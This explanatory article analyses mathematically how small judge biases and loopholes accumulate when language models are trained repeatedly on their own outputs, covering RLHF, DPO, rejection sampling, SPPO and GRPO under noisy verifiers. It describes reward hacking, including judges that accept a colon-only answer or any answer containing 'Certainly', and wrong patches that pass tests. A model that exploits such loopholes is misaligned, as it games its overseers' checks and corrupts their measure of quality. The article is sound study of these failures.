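# How small judge preferences build up when language models are trained repeatedly on their own outputs

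## The training loop and the kinds of judge error

A large language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by drawing from them. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Then, in post-training, they adjust it to answer questions and carry out tasks the way they want. Much of post-training runs in a loop in which the model writes answers to a set of prompts, something scores the answers, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The next round starts with the updated model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many such rounds.

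The judge's scores are imperfect, and the training loop can magnify a small error. Suppose answers containing a certain phrase score slightly higher, on average, than equally good answers without it. A reader would not notice this from one answer, or even fifty. But each update slightly raises the share of answers that contain the phrase, and the next round starts from that higher share, so after many rounds a once-rare phrase can dominate the model's writing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in deployed models, where a reward meant to encourage a playful style also favoured answers with words such as "goblin" and "gremlin", and the models used such words more often over several generations.

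### One round of training

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts instead of by copying examples. The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The *judge* is whatever scores or compares those answers, which may be a purpose-built model, a general language model with grading instructions, a suite of software tests, or a group of human raters. The *reward* is the number the judge gives an answer, and training adjusts the policy to increase it. *True quality* is what the developers want the reward to measure. A judge has a *preference* for a feature, in a purely statistical sense, if answers with that feature earn more reward on average than equally good answers without it.

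*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a round into four steps. First, the policy produces several answers to the same prompt, which differ because they are drawn at random. The judge then gives each answer a reward, and the training program compares each reward with the group's average. Finally, an update changes the model's parameters to make above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable. The paper likens the result to natural selection, since kinds of answer with above-average reward become a larger share of all answers.

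The judge usually scores an answer as a whole. A reward for a correct solution therefore also reinforces its opening phrase, its length and its choice of metaphor, because the update treats every word as part of one action. The policy also learns only from answers it produces, so training cannot reinforce a strategy that never appears among the samples, however high its reward would have been.

Reward alone would let the policy wander far from the capable model it started as, so most developers add a charge for distance. They pick a *reference policy* and maximise

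average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers estimate it by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the natural logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. If the two policies are identical, the estimate is zero. The number β sets the strength of this *KL penalty*, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy (some papers use the same letter for the inverse). With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as under the reference policy loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward. The penalty is largest for answers that the reference policy would almost never give.

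How far the policy can drift over many rounds depends heavily on which model serves as the reference. The reference is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began, so the penalty pulls the policy back towards the same fixed point in every round. But developers can also replace the reference with the latest policy after each round. The penalty then depends only on the distance moved in the current round, so the policy can travel a long way in small steps that each incur little penalty.

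### Four ways to run the loop

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An answer with a reward one point higher is predicted to win about 73% of comparisons. The reward model then scores new answers in place of people, while a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy (the language model being trained) under a KL penalty, which discourages it from drifting far from its starting point. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach later work followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. The reward model also learns to favor features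 that won raters over for the wrong reasons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists an authoritative tone and tidy formatting among these features.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, give a general scheme for its iterative form: the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, a labelling function marks one as the winner, training adjusts the policy on these pairs, and the new policy writes the next pairs. The training program minimises, for each pair,

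−ln σ( β [ ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] ),

where π(w) and π(l) are the policy's probabilities for the winner and the loser, and π_ref marks the same probabilities under the reference policy. The quantity falls as the policy shifts probability from the loser to the winner, so the comparison with the reference policy is part of the formula itself. The labels can come from people, from a stronger model or, in self-rewarding training, from the policy's own scores. A label records which answer won and leaves out by how much. When two answers are about equally good the judge must still name a winner, and a slight preference can then decide the pair outright.

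Filtered fine-tuning, also called rejection sampling, is simpler. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and the developers train the model to imitate the best ones word by word. Keeping only the top answer out of N is called *best-of-N*. Lambert reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used rejection sampling to build a set of roughly 800,000 training examples for its reasoning model R1. In these methods, the judge's preference affects the model by determining which answers are kept. If a feature appears in 10% of the sampled answers and 11% of those kept, a model that imitates the kept answers faithfully will show it in about 11% of its own answers, and the next round of filtering will start from that rate.

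Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common choice where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Researchers call that setting reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy answers each prompt several times, the checker gives each answer 1 or 0, and each answer then receives an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If three answers out of eight pass, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failing one −0.77. The update raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The same arithmetic works for any numerical reward, including grades from a language model. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies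 of judge errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

### Three kinds of judge error

No judge measures true quality exactly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of a language-model judge as a sum:

reward = true quality + B(answer) + ε.

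B is the part of the score that depends on features of the answer other than its quality, and ε is the noise in the individual judgement. Leniency that is the same for all answers does no harm in GRPO or in pairwise comparison, because those updates depend on differences between answers. B includes both mild preferences that affect a great many answers and large errors that affect almost none. These behave so differently in training that it makes sense to treat mild preferences, rare large errors and noise as three separate kinds of error.

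A rater who means to click on the left-hand answer but clicks on the right makes a fresh random error. For pass-or-fail judges, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define it as error that depends on nothing about the prompt or the answer except whether the answer is correct. A policy cannot learn to provoke such errors. They are measured by the *false-positive rate* (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and the *false-negative rate* (the share of correct answers that it rejects). Youden's index, or *J*, is the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers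 and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. But J counts errors whatever their cause, and real judges' errors are seldom purely random.

A judge is biased when it consistently favours or penalises some feature of an answer, as a teacher does who gives higher marks for neat handwriting. Language-model judges have many such biases, for instance towards long answers, flattery, and answers that praise themselves. Rule-based checkers have them too. One that compares answers character by character will reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2", which amounts to a bias against decimals. Unlike random error, a bias does not average out. If the random error in one judgement has a standard deviation of 1 point and the bias adds 0.1, the bias is too small to notice in that judgement. In the average over 1,000 answers with the favoured feature, the random error shrinks to about 0.03,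 but the bias is still 0.1. Training pools many answers, so even a bias this small can still steer the update.

A loophole is an error that only a rare strategy exploits. Gupta and Joshi's examples include language-model judges that approve an answer consisting only of a colon. They also cite an automated search that found software patches known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks it sampled from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Ordinary answers hardly ever take such forms, so a judge can look accurate on a fixed test set and still have a loophole. The loophole doesn't affect training until the policy happens on the strategy. After that, each success makes the next one more likely, and the undeserved reward can be as large as the difference between a fail and a pass.

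Egashira and colleagues class both biases and loopholes as systematic error, because the score depends on the answer itself, so the judge's error rate can change as the policy changes. Biases and loopholes differ in degree, based on how often the policy already shows the rewarded feature and how much undeserved reward that feature brings. One error they planted in a checker, passing any answer that contains the word "Certainly", falls somewhere near the middle.

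The effect of many training rounds on a policy depends on which of these errors its judge makes. In Gupta and Joshi's reading of the literature, random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty applies. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger are worse and can stop or reverse learning. Egashira and colleagues saw performance collapse even when the false-positive rate started very low. However, the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

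### Names for what goes wrong

A *spurious strategy* is a way of answering that raises the reward without raising true quality, and *reward hacking* occurs when training moves the policy towards such strategies. For reward hacking, Wang, Hao and colleagues require only that B rises while true quality stays the same, whereas a stricter definition, which Wang, Tian and colleagues quote in their survey, requires true quality to fall. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so the experiments in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) use a stronger judge from another model family to grade the same answers as the training judge every 20 training steps. A widening gap between the two scores counts as the sign of hacking.

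*Over-optimisation* is the stage of training at which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The two tend to rise together early on, but quality starts to fall once the policy produces kinds of answer that were rare in the judge's training data. Lambert's examples of what this can lead to include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches wildly wrong answers.

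"Preference accumulation" and "reward over-amplification" describe the slow build-up over rounds, but neither is an established term. Papers mostly use "accumulated tilting", "bias amplification", "over-optimisation" or "reward hacking", and some use "reward gaming" or "specification gaming" for much the same failures. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators, uses "accumulated tilting" for training that updates the reference policy after every pass. Each update tilts the probabilities towards high reward, and the next one tilts the result again.

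## How small preferences add up over rounds

For an idealised training loop, a few lines of algebra show exactly how a judge's slight preference grows over many rounds.

### One round as an exponential tilt

Training maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty, which for a single prompt comes to

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where π is the policy and both sums run over all possible answers y. The solution is

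π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the total of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we put that in place of r(y) in the objective, π_ref cancels and what remains is

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the only maximum is at π = π*. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any bounded reward. Answers with zero probability under the reference policy keep zero probability, because a policy that produced them would incur an infinite penalty.

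The change from π_ref to π*, called an *exponential tilt*, multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescales. Here too, adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because dividing by Z cancels it. With β = 0.1, if one answer scores 0.01 points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of exp(0.1), or about 1.105.

The arithmetic for a habit, such as using a particular phrase, is simplest in log-odds. If a share p of answers shows the habit, its log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), or −4.6 at 1%, 0 at 50% and +4.6 at 99%. Suppose answers with the habit score δ points more than answers without it, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The tilt then multiplies the odds by exp(δ/β), which adds δ/β to the log-odds whatever the current share is.

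### Replacing the reference after each round

Now let the policy from each round serve as the reference for the next. Round k + 1 starts from π_k and ends at

π_{k+1}(y) = π_k(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z_k.

The second round multiplies by exp(r(y)/β) a second time, the third round a third time, and after K rounds

π_K(y) = π_0(y) · exp(K·r(y)/β) / C_K,

where C_K again makes the probabilities sum to one. An appendix to *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* unrolls the recursion in this way to explain reward hacking in image models. Shu and colleagues arrive at the same formula for language models and add a useful reading of it: K rounds at penalty strength β lead to the same policy as one round at strength β/K against the original model. The exponent K·r(y)/β is the *accumulated tilt*.

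Both derivations make the idealised assumptions that the reward function stays the same in every round and that each round reaches the exact optimum of its objective.

For example, a habit might appear in 1% of answers and receive a tilt of 0.1 per round. With β = 0.1, that tilt corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.01 points.

| Rounds | Share, reference replaced each round | Share, reference fixed |
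|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 16.9% | 1.1% |
| 46 | 50.1% | 1.1% |
| 60 | 80.3% | 1.1% |
| 92 | 99.0% | 1.1% |

While the habit is rare, its share of answers doubles about every seven rounds, but at first this adds only a tenth of a percentage point per round. Near 50%, the same tilt adds 2.5 points per round. Someone who checked the model after ten rounds would find the habit in fewer than 3% of answers and might reasonably call it harmless. A habit that starts at 0.01%, a hundred times rarer, takes 92 rounds to reach half of all answers, only twice as many as one that starts at 1%.

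With a fixed reference, every round has the same solution, so the share rises to 1.1% and stays there. The KL penalty explains the difference. A policy that shows the habit half the time has a divergence of about 1.6 from the original model. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.16 points of reward, while the habit raises the average reward by about 0.005 points. With a moving reference, the 46 small divergences add up to about 0.025, about 65 times less than the single large one.

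A fixed reference offers this protection only if β is large compared with the judge's preference. At β = 0.001, the same 0.01-point advantage produces a tilt of 10, and one exact round would raise the habit from 1% to more than 99%.

A frozen reference is typical, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), but there are good reasons to replace it. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues point out that the penalty for moving away from the original model must be weak for the policy to come close to the best possible reward, and that training under a weak penalty can stall. If developers keep resetting the reference to the latest policy, each round can use a strong penalty and remain easy to solve, while the sequence of rounds still reaches the optimum. The paper's examples of such resets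 include ProRL and DeepSeek's training, and it finds that the methods behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models implicitly use the same mechanism.

Shu and colleagues also treat accumulation as a benefit. They consider a set of useful answers, each of which scores at least γ points above every answer outside the set, and show that the set's share after k exact rounds is at least

1 / ( 1 + ((1−p_0)/p_0) · exp(−kγ/β) ),

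where p_0 is its share at the start. This is the S-shaped curve of the table. It means that later rounds sample more of the useful answers, so several rounds are more likely to turn up a rare correct solution than the same number of samples from the original model. The formula applies equally to a correct proof and to a favoured phrase, provided that the reward difference is there. What the theory lacks is a direct measurement of the growth. Shu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen models are single runs, and their logs do not record how the share of useful answers changed for each prompt.

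### Steady bias against fresh noise

Real judges do not give a habit the same advantage in every round. If r_k is the reward function in round k, the same unrolling gives

π_K(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( (r_1(y) + … + r_K(y)) / β ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The accumulated tilt is then the sum of the individual tilts, and this sum treats a steady bias very differently from random error.

Suppose the habit's tilt in each round is a steady bias of 0.1 plus independent random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. In the first round, the noise is typically five times as large as the bias, so nobody could tell from that round alone which way the judge leans. After K rounds, the bias adds up to 0.1 × K, while the noise partly cancels and its sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √K. Both equal 2.5 at round 25. By round 100, the bias has contributed 10 and the noise typically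 5. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that the accumulated tilt still points against the habit falls from 42% after one round to 16% after 25 rounds and 2% after 100.

In general, the accumulated bias matches the accumulated noise after (noise/bias)² rounds. Judging four times as many answers per round would halve the noise through averaging but leave the bias unchanged, so this would happen around round six instead of round 25. A larger batch therefore makes training follow the judge's bias more closely, even though it makes training more stable in other respects.

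Fresh noise alone can make a rare habit common if nothing pulls the policy back. With no bias and the same noise of 0.5 per round, a habit that starts at 1% would appear in most answers after 100 rounds in roughly 18% of training runs. When developers repeat the training, noise promotes different habits in different runs, whereas a bias promotes the same one nearly every time. The √K rule holds only for fresh noise, because an error that recurs in every round adds up like a bias.

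### Retraining on chosen outputs

The same growth can occur without any explicit reward or KL penalty. Midjourney, an image generator, offers its users four pictures for each request and lets them pick one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures have ended up in a public dataset called JourneyDB, from which later models can learn. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop of this kind. In each round the model generates N candidates, and a chooser picks candidate x with probability

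exp(r(x)) / ( exp(r(x_1)) + … + exp(r(x_N)) ),

which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two candidates to N. The next model learns to imitate the chosen outputs. It never receives the scores or the rejected candidates.

For a model that imitates perfectly, Ferbach and colleagues derive the update

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H(x), with H(x) = E[ N·exp(r(x)) / ( exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x_1)) + … + exp(r(x_{N−1})) ) ],

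where E stands for the average over N − 1 rivals from the current model. Each output's probability is again multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. As N increases, the sum in the denominator settles down to N times its average, and H(x) approaches exp(r(x)) divided by the average of exp(r) over the model's outputs. That is an exponential tilt with β = 1. In this limit, t rounds of imitation are equivalent to one round of KL-penalised training with β = 1/t, even though nobody computed a penalty.

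A small N slows the growth. With two candidates and a habit worth δ points, the choice matters only if exactly one of the two shows the habit, which happens with probability 2p(1−p). The one with the habit then wins with probability σ(δ). The share in the next round is therefore

p² + 2p(1−p)·σ(δ) = p + p(1−p)·(2σ(δ) − 1),

and for small δ the last factor is close to δ/2. A full tilt would increase the share by about p(1−p)·δ, so choosing between two candidates roughly halves the rate of growth. The habit with a tilt of 0.1 needs about 94 rounds to go from 1% to half of all outputs, instead of 46. For N candidates and small differences the factor is (N−1)/N, which makes Midjourney's four pictures about three-quarters as effective as an unlimited number. The factor H(x) can also never exceed N, so even a huge reward cannot more than double an output's share in one round of pairwise choices.

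Ferbach and colleagues go on to show that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

((N−1)/N) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max),

where Var is the variance over the model's current outputs and r_max is the highest reward they can attain. Shu and colleagues have an even simpler version for the exact tilt: as the accumulated factor K/β increases, the average reward grows at a rate equal to its variance. For a single habit the variance is δ²·p(1−p), which is small when the habit is rare, largest at 50% and small again near 100%. This explains the shape of the curve in the table. It also means that the growth stops only when all remaining outputs earn the same reward.

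Repeated training converges on the best-scoring set of outputs that the original model could already produce. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the original model gives this set positive probability, the probability of all other outputs approaches zero as the rounds continue, while the outputs in the set keep their original proportions to one another. A judge's preference for a phrase can therefore determine which outputs remain, even if it is too weak to outweigh quality. Among answers of equal quality, those with the phrase score slightly higher, and in the limit only they remain. A preference ten times weaker leads to the same result but takes ten times as many rounds.

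To illustrate the theory, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image model on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, a simulated chooser kept 2,500 of them, and the next model was trained only on those. The reward was five times the probability of the class "airplane" according to a separate classifier, which was 92.39% accurate on test images. Over ten rounds the average reward rose steadily and the output collapsed to airplanes. This confirms the direction of the theory, but the preference was large. An image with an airplane probability of 1 had exp(5), or about 148, times the weight of an image with a probability of 0.

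A second CIFAR-10 experiment more closely resembles an unintended bias. The reward depended on how confident the classifier was in whichever class it chose, so it was not designed to favor any class. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the shares of the ten classes drifted further apart with each round. Three independent runs gave similar curves, as one would expect from a steady bias rather than noise. Precision, a measure of how realistic individual images are, rose during this drift, so inspecting single images would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers mixed real photographs into each round, the class shares stayed roughly even.

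These results assume a single judge whose preferences never change. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) use several reward functions to select outputs and prove that, under certain conditions, the model settles on a stable mixture of the outputs those functions favour. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) reports that the effect of selection can grow, shrink or reverse when several models train on each other's outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) allows users' preferences to change in response to what the model shows them.

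### Multiplicative weights and self-play

The update is much older than language models. Computer scientists call it the *multiplicative weights* algorithm, and one version, Hedge, dates from the 1990s. Hedge is for a player who must repeatedly choose among several options without knowing which will do best. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes how it gives every option a weight, picks options with probability proportional to their weights, and after each round multiplies each weight by exp(−ε × loss). Replacing negative loss with reward and ε with 1/β gives the exponential tilt with a moving reference. An appendix to *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026), a paper on pricing, gives the accumulated form, in which an option's weight after several rounds is the exponential of ε times the sum of its past rewards.

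Hedge is popular because it guarantees that, over many rounds, the player's average loss approaches that of the single best option in hindsight, even if the losses change unpredictably. It does this by adding up every past difference in score, however slight, without discounting any of them. In a training loop, the judge supplies the scores, so the guarantee applies to the reward, not to true quality. Hedge finds the option with the highest total score, and a small, steady bias toward an option adds to its total in every round.

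Repeated training is limited to what the original model could already produce, and multiplicative updates have a similar limit. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) notes that these updates cannot revive a strategy that has died out, because any multiple of zero is zero. In practice, training also cannot revive an answer that never appears among the samples.

One method applies multiplicative weights to language models deliberately. Self-play preference optimisation, or SPPO, comes from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) and treats training as a game in which the policy competes against itself. Its ideal update is

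π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · P(y beats π_t) ),

where P(y beats π_t) is the probability that the judge prefers y to a random answer from the current policy. In practice, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the judge estimates how often each one wins, and training fits the logarithm of π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y) to η times the amount by which the win rate exceeds one half. The parameter η is the inverse of β, as *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) makes explicit. The reference in each round is the policy from the round before.

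A habit's advantage in such a game stays constant even as the opponent acquires the habit too. Suppose an answer with the habit beats an equally good one without it 51% of the time, and two answers of the same kind are evenly matched. As the habit spreads, all answers face more opponents that have it, so the win rate of answers with the habit falls from nearly 51% towards 50%, and that of answers without it falls from nearly 50% towards 49%. The difference stays at exactly one percentage point, so the habit's log-odds rise by 0.01 × η in every round. With η = 10, this reproduces the table above.

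In theory, SPPO also converges to a Nash equilibrium of the game, which here means a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. For the judge with the 51% preference, the only such policy shows the habit in every answer. *RSPO* (2025) warns that after several rounds the SPPO policy can move far from the model it started as, while the judge may be accurate only on answers like those of the original model. The paper gives PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, as an example of a judge, and recommends adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticizes the size of SPPO's updates because SPPO uses the judge's margin of preference without adjusting it. The paper instead adjusts the margin according to how similar in meaning the winner and the loser are. This is especially relevant to stylistic habits, because two answers that differ only in a phrase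 mean almost the same thing.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

Real training seldom reaches the optimum of a round, because developers limit the number of update steps. If each round covers a third of the distance in log-odds and the next round takes the resulting policy as its reference, the habit in the table needs about 138 rounds instead of 46 to reach half of all answers. A habit can also climb from round to round when the reference is fixed, because the policy approaches the fixed optimum gradually, so a climb does not by itself prove that the tilt is accumulating. With a fixed reference, the climb levels off at the value that a single complete round would have reached, whereas an accumulating tilt pushes the habit past that value.

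The training steps can also deviate from the tilt. Huang and colleagues study REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method behind the common algorithms GRPO and PPO. In their single-prompt example, the original model gives a best answer at least one time in six. Training raises the average reward throughout, but it first makes the best answers exponentially rare and then takes exponentially many steps to recover them. A fixed KL penalty does not prevent this, and the failure occurs even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer.

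A plain gradient step changes an answer's parameter in proportion to both its current probability and its advantage, so a common good answer can gain probability faster than a rarer, better one. The exponential tilt doesn't depend on current probability in this way. With one parameter for each of two answers, the gradient moves the log-odds about 25 times more slowly when one answer has a probability of 1% than when both have 50%. Under plain gradient steps, a rare habit could therefore stay rare for much longer than the table suggests. It is unclear how much of this carries over to a language model, since a phrase there doesn't have its own parameter.

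In a neural network, the same parameters determine the probabilities of all answers to all prompts, so an update that favours a phrase in one context may also favour it in others. The tilt instead assumes that training can adjust each probability separately. Shu and colleagues treat such imperfections as drift. If the actual policy in a round differs from the exact one by at most some small amount, their lower bound on the share of useful answers falls by at most that amount, so small errors don't stop the growth. But the errors from each round add up in their bound on the total reward, and an error in the same direction every round would accumulate just as a judge's bias does.

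Finite samples add their own noise, which the theory of Ferbach and colleagues leaves out. If a round keeps 2,500 outputs and 1% of them show a habit, chance alone moves the count about five above or below the expected 25. A tilt of 0.1 changes it by only two or three. By the square-root rule, the accumulated bias still exceeds this noise after about four rounds, unless the habit disappears first.

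Many training programs replace the reference only partly, using a *moving average*: the new reference's parameters are η_old times the old reference's plus 1 − η_old times the current policy's. In a simple model whose log-odds are a linear function of its parameters, the reference then takes on only a fraction 1 − η_old of each round's tilt. With η_old = 0.9, the habit in the table would need about 450 rounds to reach half of all answers. The relation is not exact in a real network, but *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* reaches the same qualitative conclusion that averaging slows the accumulation without stopping it.

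That paper also tested the speed of the average on an image model, with a reward for text that software could read in the picture. In the main run, η_old rose from 0.25 to 0.999 within the first 150 of 720 steps, so the reference soon became almost stationary. When the reference followed the policy quickly instead, the reward improved faster, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable, and the pictures ended up as plain text on flat backgrounds.

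## When random judging errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad and colleagues derive an equation for how a policy changes when GRPO trains it with a judge whose errors are purely random. According to the equation, the errors slow learning but don't reverse it as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers more often, training makes the policy worse.

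### An equation for the share of bad answers

The model divides the answers to a prompt into good and bad. Let p be the share of bad answers, TPR the rate at which the judge accepts good answers, and FPR the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Youden's index is then J = TPR − FPR, and the false-negative rate FNR is 1 − TPR. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, so the average reward is

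q = (1 − p)·TPR + p·FPR = TPR − J·p,

and its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).

In GRPO, good answers therefore have an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ = J·p/σ, and bad ones have (FPR − q)/σ = −J·(1 − p)/σ. The gap between them is

J·p/σ + J·(1 − p)/σ = J/σ.

Suppose 80% of answers are bad and the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Then J is 0.7, the average reward is 0.34 and σ is 0.47. Good answers get an average advantage of +1.18 and bad ones −0.30, a gap of 1.48.

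With only two kinds of answer, a single parameter describes the policy: the log-odds of a bad answer, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). For each sampled answer, a gradient step changes z in proportion to the answer's advantage and to the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to z. That slope is 1 − p for a bad answer and −p for a good one. Bad answers make up a share p of the samples and good ones 1 − p, so the average change in z is proportional to

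p·(1 − p)·(bad advantage) − (1 − p)·p·(good advantage) = −p(1 − p)·J/σ.

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying by this second factor gives the law of motion,

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where t counts training steps and η is the learning rate.

The derivation assumes small steps, no KL penalty, and groups large enough for their averages to match q and σ. Smaller groups add random fluctuations around this path, and the size of these fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how much one update can change an answer's probability, but Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect when the steps are small.

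### Three regimes

Since η, σ and the squared factor are never negative, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of J. If J is positive, the share of bad answers falls towards zero. If J is zero, good and bad answers have the same average advantage, so accuracy changes only through random sampling. If J is negative, training increases the share of bad answers until almost no good ones are left. A judge that accepts 60% of wrong answers and 50% of correct ones, for example, has a negative J.

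Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", because training reaches the same end point with a noisy judge as with a perfect one, but at a different speed. They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge. The estimate is exact if the judge makes both kinds of error equally often and half the answers are bad. When 95% of the answers are bad, training with the same judge is about four times slower than with a perfect one, because the judge's false acceptances also raise σ.

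Noise costs more again late in training, when most answers are good. If the judge sometimes rejects good answers, σ approaches a fixed value σ₀ = √(FNR·(1 − FNR)), and the share of bad answers eventually shrinks as

p ≈ σ₀ / (η·J·t).

If it never rejects a good answer, σ shrinks along with p, and the decay is faster:

p ≈ 4 / (η²·J·t²).

Without false rejections, rewards in a group of mostly good answers barely vary, so a single bad answer gets a very large negative advantage. False rejections add variation unrelated to quality, which makes that negative advantage smaller. Under the law, if a judge accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones, reducing the share of bad answers from 10% to 1% takes about four times as long as with a perfect judge, and reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes about twelve times as long. After a fixed number of steps, a noisy judge leaves the policy less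 accurate, even though the theoretical end point is the same.

With a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy, training instead stops where the pull of the reward balances that of the penalty. Rad and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such point. When J is positive, the share of bad answers at that point lies between zero and the reference policy's share. A smaller J weakens the reward's pull but not the penalty's, so the policy stays closer to the reference. Suppose the reference gives bad answers half the time and β is one-twentieth of η. In the two-answer model, training ends at about 3% bad answers with a perfect judge and about 8% with the judge from the last example. When J is negative, even a very small penalty prevents total collapse, but the policy still ends up worse than the reference.

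### Why rare answers grow slowly

The law of motion contains the factor p(1 − p) twice. One of the two converts log-odds into probability and appears under an exact exponential tilt as well. The additional one arises because a rare answer seldom appears in the samples, so plain gradient steps, unlike an exact tilt, change its log-odds only slowly. Rad and colleagues show that the additional factor disappears if each update maximises the average advantage minus a KL penalty for moving away from the latest policy. In the limit of small steps this gives

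dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p(1 − p),

which is the exponential tilt in continuous time.

GRPO's division by σ partly makes up for the slow start. With a perfect judge, the log-odds move about five times more slowly when 1% of answers are good than when half are. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, the same comparison gives a factor of about 16, because false acceptances keep σ high even when good answers are rare.

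A correct strategy that starts ten times rarer would need about ten times as many steps to become common under such a judge, and about three times as many under a perfect one. Under an exact tilt, it would need only a fixed number of extra rounds, which is about 23 if the tilt is 0.1 per round.

The additional factor also affects how equally good answers compete. An exact tilt preserves their proportions, but in Rad and colleagues' version with several strategies of each kind, the most common good strategy gradually displaces the other good ones. The bad strategies become more equal in frequency as their total share shrinks. This evening out slows the decline, because a share spread over many bad strategies is harder to remove than the same share concentrated in one.

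### The test on Python tasks

To test the law, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to write Python programs, using 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems. They checked each program with software tests, then flipped the verdicts at random with chosen probabilities. Each group had eight programs, and training ran without a KL penalty for two passes through the data, or 1,410 steps. The researchers repeated each setting five times and measured the share of validation problems the model solved at the first attempt, which was 12.8% before training.

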